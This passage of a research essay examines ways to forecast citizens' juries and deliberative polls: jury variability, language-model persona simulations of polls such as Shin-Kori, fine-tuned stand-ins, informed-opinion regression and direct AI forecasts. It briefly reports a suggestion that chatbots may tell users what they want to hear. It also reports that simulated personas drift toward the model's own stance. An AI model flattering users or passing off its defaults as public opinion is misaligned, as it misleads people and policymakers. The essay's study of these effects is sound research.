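| Exempt conscientious objectors | 13–0 | 9–0 | 6–8 | 3–10 |

All four juries supported mandates but split on the other four proposals. Four juries make six pairs, so the five proposals give 30 comparisons. If a tie counts as a rejection, the juries agreed in 16 of the 30 (53 percent), about as often as coin tosses would. The corresponding limit on the Brier score is 0.23. A forecaster asked whether "an Australian jury" would withhold payments could hardly have improved on 50 percent without knowing which jury it was.

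The 53 percent figure reflects both chance in who was selected and real differences between places and times. Canberra's jury met in 2021. The others met in 2022, after another year of the pandemic, and by then the organisers had added a question about COVID vaccination. Launceston's members were also better educated than those of the other juries.

The nine voting members of the Launceston jury were unanimous on all five proposals and on the COVID question. If they reached unanimity by persuading one another, ρ was close to 1 and the nine votes contain little more information than one. Deliberation also moved juries in different directions, with support for mandates weakening in Canberra at the stage when it strengthened elsewhere.

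Three Scottish juries on wind farms differed even more. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports the jurors' support for wind power on a scale from −12 to +12. The average in Aberfeldy, which had a large wind farm nearby, fell from 4.3 to 2.3. In Coldstream, which had none, it fell from 2.7 to 0.9. In Helensburgh, where a developer was planning one, it fell from 0.4 to −8.2.

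Helensburgh's average dropped by 7 points on the first day, when jurors heard the witnesses, and this was most of its total fall. Aberfeldy's jurors heard the same five witnesses, and their average dropped by about 1 point. A forecaster who had studied only the evidence would have missed this difference. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the planned wind farm made people wary, but they also found that recruitment had gone wrong. Most of those who failed to turn up in Helensburgh had been moderate supporters of wind power, and the one remaining supporter felt like "the only one". The local controversy and the missing supporters could each have produced the result, and a study with one jury per town cannot separate their effects.

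### The cheapest way to get better evidence

None of these juries had more than 18 members, so they provide almost no direct evidence about a deliberative poll of several hundred people. Researchers could begin to fill this gap by estimating ρ from existing polls that recorded which room each person sat in. They would compare how much average opinion varies between rooms with how much individual opinion varies within them, before and after discussion. With 60 rooms of ten people, the estimate for one question would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a ρ of 0.10 from zero but not from 0.05. The online poll that Goyal and colleagues linked to its transcripts had about this many rooms for each set of topics.

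Thompson and colleagues describe a larger source, an experiment by Esterling and colleagues that randomly assigned 2,793 people to tables of about eight in 19 American town halls. Researchers could use it to measure how much answers to the same questions vary between tables and between towns. Collecting the separate votes from other paired juries would also take little effort. Connected Health Cities (2017), for instance, put the same questions about health data to 18 people in Manchester and, a week later, to 18 in York.

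Data from past polls cannot show what would have happened with different moderators and experts, because all participants in a poll usually attend the same plenary sessions. To find out, organisers could recruit 500 people as usual and randomly split them into two panels of 250. Each panel would meet on the same weekend with the same booklet, but with its own moderators and experts, chosen under the same rules. The organisers could still combine the results for their original purpose, so the only added cost would be the extra staff and speakers.

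Under the earlier assumptions for a poll, the shares in the two panels should typically differ by about 5.5 points if only the draw and the small groups matter. If moderators and experts add 3 points of variation to each panel, the typical difference rises to about 7. Telling 5.5 from 7 reliably would take roughly fifty unrelated questions. Results on questions within one poll tend to be correlated, so organisers would have to split several polls on different subjects to get a usable figure.

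## Simulating the participants with language models

One way to forecast a mini-public's decisions is to simulate its participants with a language model. Leike wanted to fine-tune a model for this, but a developer can also try an off-the-shelf one. The developer describes several hundred people to the model, asks it to answer the poll's questions as each of them, and counts the answers.

### The steps of a simulation

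A persona simulation copies the stages of a deliberative poll. The developer writes a profile for each participant, for example a 52-year-old woman in Busan who works in sales and supports no party. A language model reads the profile and the survey question and answers as that woman. It then reads the briefing and answers again. The developer puts the personas into small groups, and the model writes a few sentences for each persona in turn, with the discussion so far in its prompt. After several rounds, the personas answer the survey a last time, and the developer uses these final answers as the forecast.

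A forecast is scored only on its final number, so a developer with hundreds of past polls to test on could ignore how the simulation arrives at it. With only one or two polls, a correct answer may be luck, so it makes sense to also check how the simulation reached it. The personas have to start with the opinions of the people they represent. They also have to change those opinions for reasons that would move real people, because otherwise the simulation will go wrong as soon as the briefing or the group changes.

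Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) checked both conditions for individual participants in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six language models then simulated each participant from a profile of demographic details and personality traits.

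When the prompt included a participant's real first answer, five of the six models showed no overall lean in their final answers, but they still missed individual participants' answers by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the first answer from the participant's profile, all six got both the starting and final opinions wrong. In further tests on three of the models, removing demographic and personality details made no consistent difference as long as the prompt kept the first answer. This is a problem for simulating a panel that nobody has surveyed yet, because its members' first answers are not available.

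The models did no better at predicting which reasons people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues had each participant rank the three comments by how convincing they were, and the models' rankings had almost no correlation with the participants'. Participants disagreed a good deal about which comments were convincing, so their rankings would have been hard for any method to predict. But the models ranked much the same comments highest whichever participant they were simulating.

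Errors may also build up over a long debate, since each round starts from the opinions at the end of the previous one. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

### Simulating the Shin-Kori panel

The committee behind South Korea's 2017 poll on the Shin-Kori reactors released the individual records of its first survey, which allows a much fuller test. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues sampled 498 of these records to match the panel's mix of age, sex and initial opinion. They turned each record into a persona with an age, sex, province, occupation and party, but left out the respondent's views on the reactors.

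Six language models each played all 498 personas. The personas said whether they would resume or halt construction, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again. They then debated in 83 groups of six, where each persona spoke three times. The table gives the percentage for resuming among those who took a side:

| | First survey | After the briefing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
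| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The personas' initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 percent across the models, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 came within the margin of error of the panel's 57 percent. The models were much better at identifying which groups were more supportive. Of the 21 pairs of groups (by sex, age, region or party) whose real support differed by more than 5 points, each model put at least 17 in the right order. But their estimates of support within a group were off by 10 to 32 points on average. On eight ordinary survey questions about environmental and family policy, the six models' personas missed Korean public opinion by a similar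 margin, 23 to 31 points on average.

Reading the briefing slightly raised the panel's support for resuming but lowered support in five of the six models. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were within 4 points of the panel at this stage, but only because they had started far too high and then moved in the wrong direction. Both would have looked like good predictors if the test had stopped there.

In the debate, support in these two models fell by another 18 points, while the real panel's share hardly moved in three days of discussion. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting, but the panel had chosen to resume. A forecaster who treated the six models' agreement as strong evidence and gave resuming a 10 percent chance would have received a penalty of 0.81, against 0.25 for answering 50 percent. The models probably lean the same way on nuclear power, in which case their agreement adds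 little evidence. Running ten thousand personas instead of 498 would have reduced the sampling error but not the shared lean.

A forecast of no change from the panel's first survey missed the final share by 2.2 points, and every debate did worse. The most accurate debate used GPT-4.1-mini, the oldest of the six models, and missed by 10.1 points.

This comparison puts the simulations at a slight disadvantage, because the forecast of no change uses the panel's first answers, which the profiles left out. Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which each persona's first speaking prompt included the side the real respondent had taken. The best of these runs still missed by 5.4 points, although two of the six came within the margin of error.

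Little of even that improvement came from the debate, because the personas mostly stayed on the side the prompt gave them. About 36 percent of the respondents had been undecided, so the models had to choose a side for them. If all the other personas kept their sides, the undecided ones must have split about 48 to 52 against resuming in the best run and 18 to 82 in the worst. The panel's own undecided members had split in about the same proportion as everyone else, so simply assuming that they would do so would have been more accurate than the simulation for the only group whose side the prompt had not supplied.

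### Opinion change without a discussion

To test whether the personas were influencing one another, Jang and colleagues repeated the debates as monologues. Each persona spoke as often as before, but its prompt contained only its own earlier statements. The final shares differed from those of the debates by at most 9 points, whereas most of the changes of opinion should have disappeared if the discussion had caused them. For four of the six models, the monologues ended closer to the real panel than the debates did.

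A separate set of debates on the environmental and family policy questions gave much the same result. Depending on the model, 41 to 50 percent of personas changed sides in the debates and 39 to 44 percent in the monologues. The other participants did have some effect, since in most models a debate and a monologue with the same personas differed slightly more than two runs of the same monologue, mainly on the question that had divided the personas most evenly.

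Most of the movement seems to come from the models themselves. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups reached nearly the same final position whether they started unanimously for a proposal, unanimously against it, or evenly split. With GPT-6-luna, groups that began unanimously in favour of improving the school curriculum ended unanimously in favour of expanding childcare instead. In 2024, Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar tendency for simulated partisans to drift towards the model's own stance, whatever persona the prompt assigned.

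This kind of drift is especially troublesome for value questions. A developer who simulates citizens to learn what they would want from a chatbot may get back the chatbot's default answer, attributed to several hundred fictional citizens. The simulated assembly in *Utility Engineering* has the same risk because a single model played every citizen.

Developers can suppress the drift, but then few of the personas change their minds. With no reminder of their starting position, about half the personas changed sides. When a line in the first speaking prompt stated that position, the share fell to between 0 and 27 percent, depending on the model and on how the researchers assigned the positions. Developers can therefore get a lot of opinion change or very little by editing the prompt, and they would need a real poll to know which amount was right.

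Reading the transcripts doesn't reveal the problem either. Two other language models graded the transcripts for quality of reasoning, concern for the common good, and respect. The sealed monologues scored at least as well as the debates on all three. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as well as a normal debate on most measures, including how often speakers responded to one another. A developer who read a few of these debates and found them thoughtful could not tell from that whether the final vote was realistic.

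### Who made the argument, and which plant it was about

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the source of an argument mattered. They gave each persona an argument against the side it had taken after the briefing. The wording stayed the same, but the prompt presented it as the persona's own last statement, as an expert's view, as a remark by another participant, or with no source at all. The table gives the percentage of personas that moved to the side the argument supported:

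| Model | Own statement | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

In every model, an argument was less persuasive when it was attributed to another participant than when it was attributed to no one. This is a bad sign for a simulated discussion, although no people took the same test, and real participants might also discount a remark from an unnamed stranger. More strangely, the first column shows that most personas abandoned their position when the prompt claimed that they had just argued the opposite, so they may have been keeping their answers consistent with the prompt more than weighing the argument.

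When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, all of them correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Each could still produce the opposite verdict when it played the panel's participants, so the models did not fail because they didn't know the result.

Memories of the real case might have distorted the personas' answers, so the researchers reran the simulation with invented names. They renamed Shin-Kori 5 and 6 "Garam units 1 and 2" and removed the date and most local place names. No model's result moved more than 2 points closer to the real one, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45 to 19 percent, so these changes affected its answers more than the debate had.

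All this evidence comes from one poll, and the simulation was much less thorough than the real process. The real participants had a month of study and three days of moderated sessions, while the personas had two summaries totalling fewer than 700 Korean characters and a debate of eighteen short speeches per group. Each profile contained five facts about a person. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They could compare only the totals from the later surveys because the committee had not released individual answers. A more detailed simulation of the same panel might do better, but these results count against the cheap version that a developer would be tempted to run on thousands of questions.

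### Personas that read the America in One Room briefing

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a simpler simulation of the 2019 poll in Dallas. They built a persona for each of the 526 participants from 13 characteristics, including party, age, income and state. The personas answered questions from the poll, read balanced briefing material and answered again, without debating. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 selected questions, and the other four models answered 20.

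Five of the questions measured hostility towards the other party's supporters. For example, they asked participants how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, that "those people" were not thinking clearly. The average changes were:

| | Personas | Change on the five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
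| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab interpret a negative number as less hostility. On that reading, hostility fell slightly among the real participants, fell five to seven times as much in three models' simulations, barely changed in DeepSeek V3's, and rose in GPT-5.1's.

The participants' figure is too small, however, because agreeing with one of the five statements, that the other side has "good reasons", is a sign of less hostility rather than more. Participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which cancels much of the fall on the other four in a plain average. Reversing the item changes the participants' figure from −0.21 to −0.62, GPT-5.1's to +0.53 and Gemini's to −1.31. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but Gemini's shift is now about twice the participants' instead of six and a half times. Wali and Tayyab give item-by-item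 results only for these two models, so the same correction isn't possible for the others.

A bigger difficulty is that the participants spent a weekend talking with their political opponents, while the personas only read a briefing. Meeting opponents may well be what softened the participants' views of them. If so, a persona that barely changes after reading, like DeepSeek's, could be a fair imitation of a person who only read the briefing. Nobody gave the Dallas briefing to a separate group of people without the discussion, so this can't be checked against human results.

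The comparison therefore can't show whether the models respond to a briefing as human readers would, but it can show whether briefing some personas is a good way to forecast a deliberative poll. A developer who used GPT-5.1 this way would have wrongly predicted that the weekend would make people more hostile to the other party.

One control experiment suggests that the briefing's arguments explain only part of the change in the personas' answers. Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. The GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas each became 0.75 points less hostile. As in the sealed monologues, the answers shifted even though the personas had read nothing relevant to the question.

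The wording of the question also affected the results. Participants understood from the context that "those people" meant the other party, but the personas may not have. When Wali and Tayyab named the party and left out independents, GPT-5.1's shift was +0.24 and Gemini's was −0.34, both much closer to the human figure. But on a different question, Gemini's personas then wrongly became more critical of their own party.

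GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which most forecasts of a deliberative poll would concern. It moved in the opposite direction from the participants on 12 of 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five questions about the other party. Getting the direction right on most policy questions is useful, but a forecaster would also need the size of the change to tell whether a majority will switch sides.

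Wali and Tayyab tried several fixes. Showing GPT-5.1's personas what others in their group had said cut its shift from +0.50 to +0.17, but doing the same with Gemini raised its overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini no longer moved in the wrong direction on any question, but it still overshot nearly sixfold. Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small real poll first, measuring how much the model exaggerates, and scaling down its results by that amount. This would work if the exaggeration were stable, but Gemini's shift fell by three quarters when the question named the party, so a correction from one set of questions may be wrong for the next.

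### Training personas on real discussions

Fine-tuning on recorded discussions, Leike's original idea, gives better results than prompting alone. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement such as "Euthanasia can be justified" on a six-point scale and gave a reason. They then wrote short posts, chatted online with each of the other three in turn, and rated the statement again. Language-model personas built from the participants' demographic details, first ratings, reasons and opening posts then held the same discussions.

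The personas' opinions converged too much. The spread of private opinions (their standard deviation) shrank by 0.10 points in the real groups but by 0.34 in those simulated with Llama-3.1-8B. After Chuang and colleagues trained the model on some of the human discussions, the spread shrank by 0.06 in groups it had not seen. Two other small models also improved, and all three improved even on topics missing from their training data.

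This is the most encouraging result so far, but it concerns how much opinions differ within a group, not what the group decides. A simulated group can narrow its differences by the right amount and still settle on the wrong side. The trained models also still made errors in predicting how individuals changed. The discussions lasted less than half an hour, with no briefing or experts. The personas began with each person's real opinion, so a developer would have to survey the panel before simulating it.

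Researchers disagree about why simulated opinions move. Chuang and colleagues found that untrained personas moved too far towards their discussion partners' positions. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) likewise reports that models change their answers more easily than people do after seeing others' opinions. Jang and colleagues, by contrast, found that personas discount their peers.

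These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A persona that starts at one extreme will usually meet a more moderate partner, so if it drifts towards the middle, it will seem to be following its partner even if it would have drifted alone. Rerunning the *DEBATE* discussions without letting personas see each other's messages would help to separate the two explanations. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) statistically divides each change of opinion into the influence of others, the model's bias on the topic, and noise. To help personas keep their starting views, it also tries fine-tuning a model on Telegram messages about climate change, with a separate version for each of five levels of opinion.

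In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to stand in for particular people. They used a procedure much like the Habermas Machine's. They argue that a stand-in is good if replacing the person with it doesn't change the expected value that the participants place on the outcome, even if it doesn't reproduce the person's words. Like the forecasting proposal, this test judges the simulation by the group's outcome. They conclude that training such stand-ins is feasible. However, as with the Habermas Machine, the outcome is a statement that the group can accept rather than a decision on the policy.

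### Uses in deliberation practice

A simulation can be useful even if it predicts the votes wrongly. Rountree and Gastil argue in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) that organisers should use simulations to support human judgment, not to replace it. One of their examples is training facilitators. A trainee could step into a simulated argument as it unfolds, try to bring in a quiet participant, and repeat the exercise if it goes badly. For this purpose the personas only have to behave plausibly in conversation, which current models do fairly well.

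Simulations could also help organisers find arguments that a briefing has missed. In the debates that Jang and colleagues graded, the average persona gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first speech and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters of the personas had given reasons for both sides by the end. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri, at the University of Zurich, is testing whether language-model speakers based on patterns of argument from real citizens' assemblies can voice perspectives that a small group lacks.

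Jang and colleagues had no human data to check whether the many arguments the personas produced were the ones people would raise. Researchers could partly check this against Shin-Kori by asking the personas the final survey's open question about compensation and seeing whether they mention the people living near the plants, as the real members did.

Rountree and Gastil's other main example is quick consultation. In an epidemic, a health official may have to decide on travel restrictions within days, long before anyone could convene an assembly. A simulated debate could list likely objections in minutes, and the official could then ask affected groups what the list is missing. That seems reasonable if the official uses the output only as a list of objections. If the official also reads the simulated vote as a sign of what the public will accept, they are again using the simulation as a forecast,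 and there may be no time to check it. Rountree and Gastil warn about bias and a lack of transparency in these systems.

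## Forecasting the result without simulating the debate

A developer who only needs to know how a mini-public will vote can predict the result directly, without simulating the participants. The simplest method needs one survey and a line of arithmetic. Other methods need a knowledge quiz, a few hundred short conversations between people and a chatbot, or written opinions from each panel member. The developer can also ask a strong AI model for a probability.

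### Starting from the first survey

Predicting no change from the panel's first survey worked very well for the Shin-Kori reactors and badly for the Wolseong storage site. A developer can improve on it by taking into account how far opinion usually moves. Let m be the average rating before deliberation on the scale from 0 to 10, d the average shift in comparable past polls, and s the standard deviation of those shifts. If the shifts roughly follow a normal distribution, the probability that the final average will be above 5 is

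Φ((m + d − 5)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

Suppose s is 0.8 and past shifts went equally often in both directions, so d is 0. A proposal that starts at 5.4 then has a 69 percent chance of finishing above the midpoint, and one that starts at 6.6 has a 98 percent chance. A single base rate for changing sides, such as the 27 percent calculated from the Dallas poll, would give both proposals the same chance.

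The choice of comparable polls matters when d is not 0. A climate proposal that starts at 4.8 has a 40 percent chance if d is 0, but a 65 percent chance if earlier climate polls moved opinion half a point towards action. The direction of movement differs so much between topics that a developer with no earlier polls on the topic should set d to 0 and choose a larger s.

### What people would think if they knew more

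Informed-opinion regression tries to predict the direction of movement from an ordinary survey. The survey asks for people's opinions, tests their political knowledge with a short quiz, and records characteristics such as age and education. A statistical model then estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among otherwise similar people. With one characteristic, the model could be

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = a + bKᵢ + cXᵢ + dKᵢXᵢ

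Here pᵢ is the probability that person i supports the proposal, Kᵢ is the person's quiz score from 0 to 1, and Xᵢ is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for everyone else. The last term lets knowledge have a different effect in the two groups. Its coefficient, d, is unrelated to the shift above. After estimating the four coefficients, the analyst sets every Kᵢ to 1, recalculates each person's probability, and averages the results to estimate support among a fully informed public.

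For example, take a proposal that chatbots should refuse to give medical advice. With invented figures, in percent:

| | Share of the public | Well informed | Support among the less informed | Support among the well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Degree | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Current support is 51 percent. If everyone were well informed, support would be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40, or 58 percent. Yet only 47 percent of people who are already well informed support the proposal, because most of them have degrees and people with degrees tend to oppose it. A forecaster who copied the opinions of the well informed would therefore have wrongly predicted that the proposal would lack majority support.

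In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels used this approach to estimate how closely people's votes in the presidential elections of 1972 to 1992 matched the votes they would have cast if fully informed. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Political Knowledge* summarises Bartels's results and later ones. Bartels estimated that Democrats did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. Similar studies of Canadian, Swedish and European Parliament elections found average effects of 2.3 to 3.5 points.

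The effects on policy opinions seem to be larger. Scott Althaus compared actual opinion with the simulated opinion of a fully informed public across many American survey questions and found an average difference of 6.5 points. The collective preference changed on nearly half of the questions about how the country is governed. The simulated public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on morality and the limits of government.

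These estimates describe a public that nobody has observed, but a deliberative poll offers one way to check them. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same respondents and found broadly similar estimates. Since the regression needs only a survey, this is encouraging for a developer who can't afford a poll. But Sturgis also found that knowledge had only modest effects on collective opinion on most issues, because individual differences tended to cancel out. When opinion barely moves, a forecast of no change will also be broadly right. The informative cases are the minority of issues on which collective opinion shifted substantially. For those, a developer would want to know how often the regression got the direction right and whether its error was smaller than that of a no-change forecast.

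There is also reason to expect the regression to predict wrongly, because the usual quiz covers general knowledge, such as how institutions work and where the parties stand, whereas a briefing teaches facts about one policy. Gilens (2005), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes on foreign aid, influence Americans' judgments in ways that general knowledge scores don't capture. Part of his evidence came from randomised experiments, so that part doesn't depend on comparing people who already knew different things.

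A developer could write the quiz from the briefing instead. But if the subject is new, hardly anyone will get full marks, so the model will have to extrapolate from people who know a little to people who know a lot.

The regression also assumes that learning about politics in a weekend is equivalent to following it for years. Ahlstrom-Vij discusses Michael Hannon's suggestion that strong partisanship makes people both seek out political knowledge and reason in favour of their own side. If Hannon is right, some of the difference between informed and uninformed people's views comes from partisanship, and a briefing would not reproduce that part. Controlling for age and education doesn't remove this problem.

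Another common objection is that the quizzes are elitist, since a voter can choose sensibly without knowing the name of the chief justice. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that such questions only have to indicate wider knowledge, much as a symptom indicates a disease. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the quiz only has to improve predictions.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

A developer could also put ordinary people through a much shorter process and see which way their opinions move. *DeliberationBench*, a 2026 experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, provides the best evidence on this, although they designed it to judge whether chatbots influence users in a desirable way rather than to forecast polls.

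Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. All participants rated the proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The 65 proposals came from four past deliberative polls, so the researchers could compare the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll.

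The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average shifts among everyone who discussed their topic were positively associated with the deliberative shifts, both on the 29 proposals about American policy (p = 0.02) and on the 36 about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group, which talked about travel, showed no significant association on either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This suggests that the association depended at least partly on discussing the topic, not just on using a chatbot or answering the survey twice. However, the control group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a weak association would have been harder to detect.

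The p-values show that the association is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a forecaster needs to know how strong it is. Both p-values would imply a correlation of about 0.4 if they came from a standard test that treats the proposals as independent. If the test allowed for similarities between proposals on the same topic, the implied correlation could be higher. With a correlation of 0.4, and shifts equally likely to go either way, the two processes would move opinion in the same direction on about 63 percent of proposals. Predicting the size of the deliberative shift from the chatbot shift would give a typical error only about 8 percent smaller than always predicting the average past shift.

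Larger samples would probably raise the measured correlation, since random error in both sets of shifts weakens it. Only about 255 people discussed each topic with a chatbot, and the original polls had between 393 and 962 American participants. The data and code are public, so a developer could calculate exactly how often the two shifts went in the same direction. A better test would be to fit the relationship on three of the polls and predict the fourth, which would show whether the method beats a no-change forecast on questions it hasn't been fitted to.

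Talking to a chatbot did not change the spread of opinion the way deliberation did. The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations but fell by 0.13 in the original polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

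The contrast in overall spread is less clear than these figures suggest. The increase in spread after the chatbot conversations was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Goyal and colleagues also found that, in the Meta forums, opinions converged even among people who had not deliberated, so discussion may not explain all of the narrowing in the polls. A developer could still use chatbot conversations to predict the average rating, but should estimate the spread from past polls.

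The six chatbots had similar effects on people's opinions, even though participants liked some much more than others. This makes the method less sensitive to the choice of chatbot, but it also means that averaging over all six may do little to remove a political lean they share.

### Models that stand in for individuals

A developer can train a model on what many people wrote or chose, instead of prompting it with a description of a person. This requires far more data than a single survey provides, and the published experiments have predicted only parts of a deliberation.

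Jarrett and colleagues call their stand-ins for participants digital representatives. In discussions run like the Habermas Machine's, a representative replaced the participant at only one step, criticizing the draft group statement. It received the question, the person's opinion and the draft, and wrote the criticism that person might have made. The training data came from 1,828 people, and the test used 462 others discussing different questions.

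One participant in a discussion of a wealth tax supported it but worried that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model likewise wrote that the tax should not be so severe that people would leave. The smaller model only praised the draft.

When trained models wrote criticisms in place of everyone in the group, the group's estimated satisfaction with the final statement fell little or not at all, but it fell significantly when untrained models wrote them. Replacing only one person's criticism was an easier test, because the system that drafts the statements tends to ignore unusual comments.

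But another language model estimated the participants' satisfaction with the new statements. No participants rated them, and Jarrett and colleagues say future work should ask real people. The representatives also worked from each person's written opinion, so a developer would first have to recruit the panel and collect its opinions. To forecast the panel's verdict on a policy, the developer would still need a model of how each person votes after the discussion. Although the work is dated 2025, *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) cites it as a 2023 workshop paper.

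Votes are easier to predict than written criticisms. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from a website where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education, location and political orientation.

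The best model, Llama 2, predicted 77 percent of the choices correctly, and the next best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 70 percent. The models usually did better than the rule that people always prefer their own side's policies. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same programme, where that rule doesn't apply. But all of them were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. A forecast built on them could therefore be wrong about a group even if its overall accuracy was high.

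Gudiño and colleagues then tested whether a model could make up for a small sample. They calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons it won, and checked how well a sample's win rates matched those of all 267 volunteers. A random 5 percent sample had only 13 people and about 13 comparisons per policy, and its win rates had a squared correlation of about 0.30 with the full group's. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more volunteers raised this to about 0.75. With a 25 percent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

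Most of what the model added to the smallest sample probably came from its original training, since data from 13 people can't teach it much about Brazilian politics. The extra training was still necessary, because without it the models always picked whichever policy came first.

These models are now several generations old, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what current ones could do. A larger limitation for forecasting is that the participants did not deliberate. The method estimates what people think now, so it could replace part of the first survey, but the developer would still have to predict how deliberation would change those views. The participants were also volunteers, and Gudiño and colleagues make no claim about Brazilians in general.

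### Asking a strong model for a probability

The developer can also ask the model to forecast the verdict directly, as it would any other future event. The prompt would contain the protocol, the briefing, the exact ballot and, if available, the panel's first survey. It could also include results from earlier polls and the estimates from the regression or the chatbot conversations. The model would then give a probability for every possible result, including that the body rejects the question. It doesn't have to play individual panelists, such as a 52-year-old saleswoman from Busan, and it can take into account that panels like hers have usually kept their initial majority.

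AI systems have become very good at forecasting in general. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares its professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot in the 2026 results.

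The results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents could probably forecast as well as skilled humans. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

Combining several models seems sensible, but the developer should choose them by their forecasting record. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the team of the best ten did.

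It is unclear whether this skill extends to mini-publics. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, and says researchers now need to learn how much worse they perform on other kinds. These include conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

Predicting what an assembly will decide when it meets in March is a traditional forecasting question. But most of the verdicts a developer wants would come from assemblies that nobody is going to convene, so the forecaster has to predict what an assembly would decide if it met. The forecaster also has less evidence than in an election, where there are frequent polls and a long record of similar contests. A ballot on how many payments an AI assistant should refuse may have no close precedent.

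A direct forecast could also share a weakness of the simulations. If a model tends to predict that well-informed citizens will come to share its default view, its forecasts will err in the same direction as the personas did. A developer could check whether the model overestimates support for the options it favours when asked for its own opinion.

There seems to be no published test of direct AI forecasts on mini-publics whose results the models could not have known. For now, the evidence for this method comes from its record on other questions. That record is strong enough to make it the first method to try, especially since it costs little per question, but not strong enough to justify relying on it without such a test.

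### Why past polls make a poor test

Asking a model about past polls doesn't test its ability to forecast if its training data included the results. The six models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* had all learned the outcome at Shin-Kori, so they could have given it a probability of 100 percent and received a perfect score without any ability to forecast.

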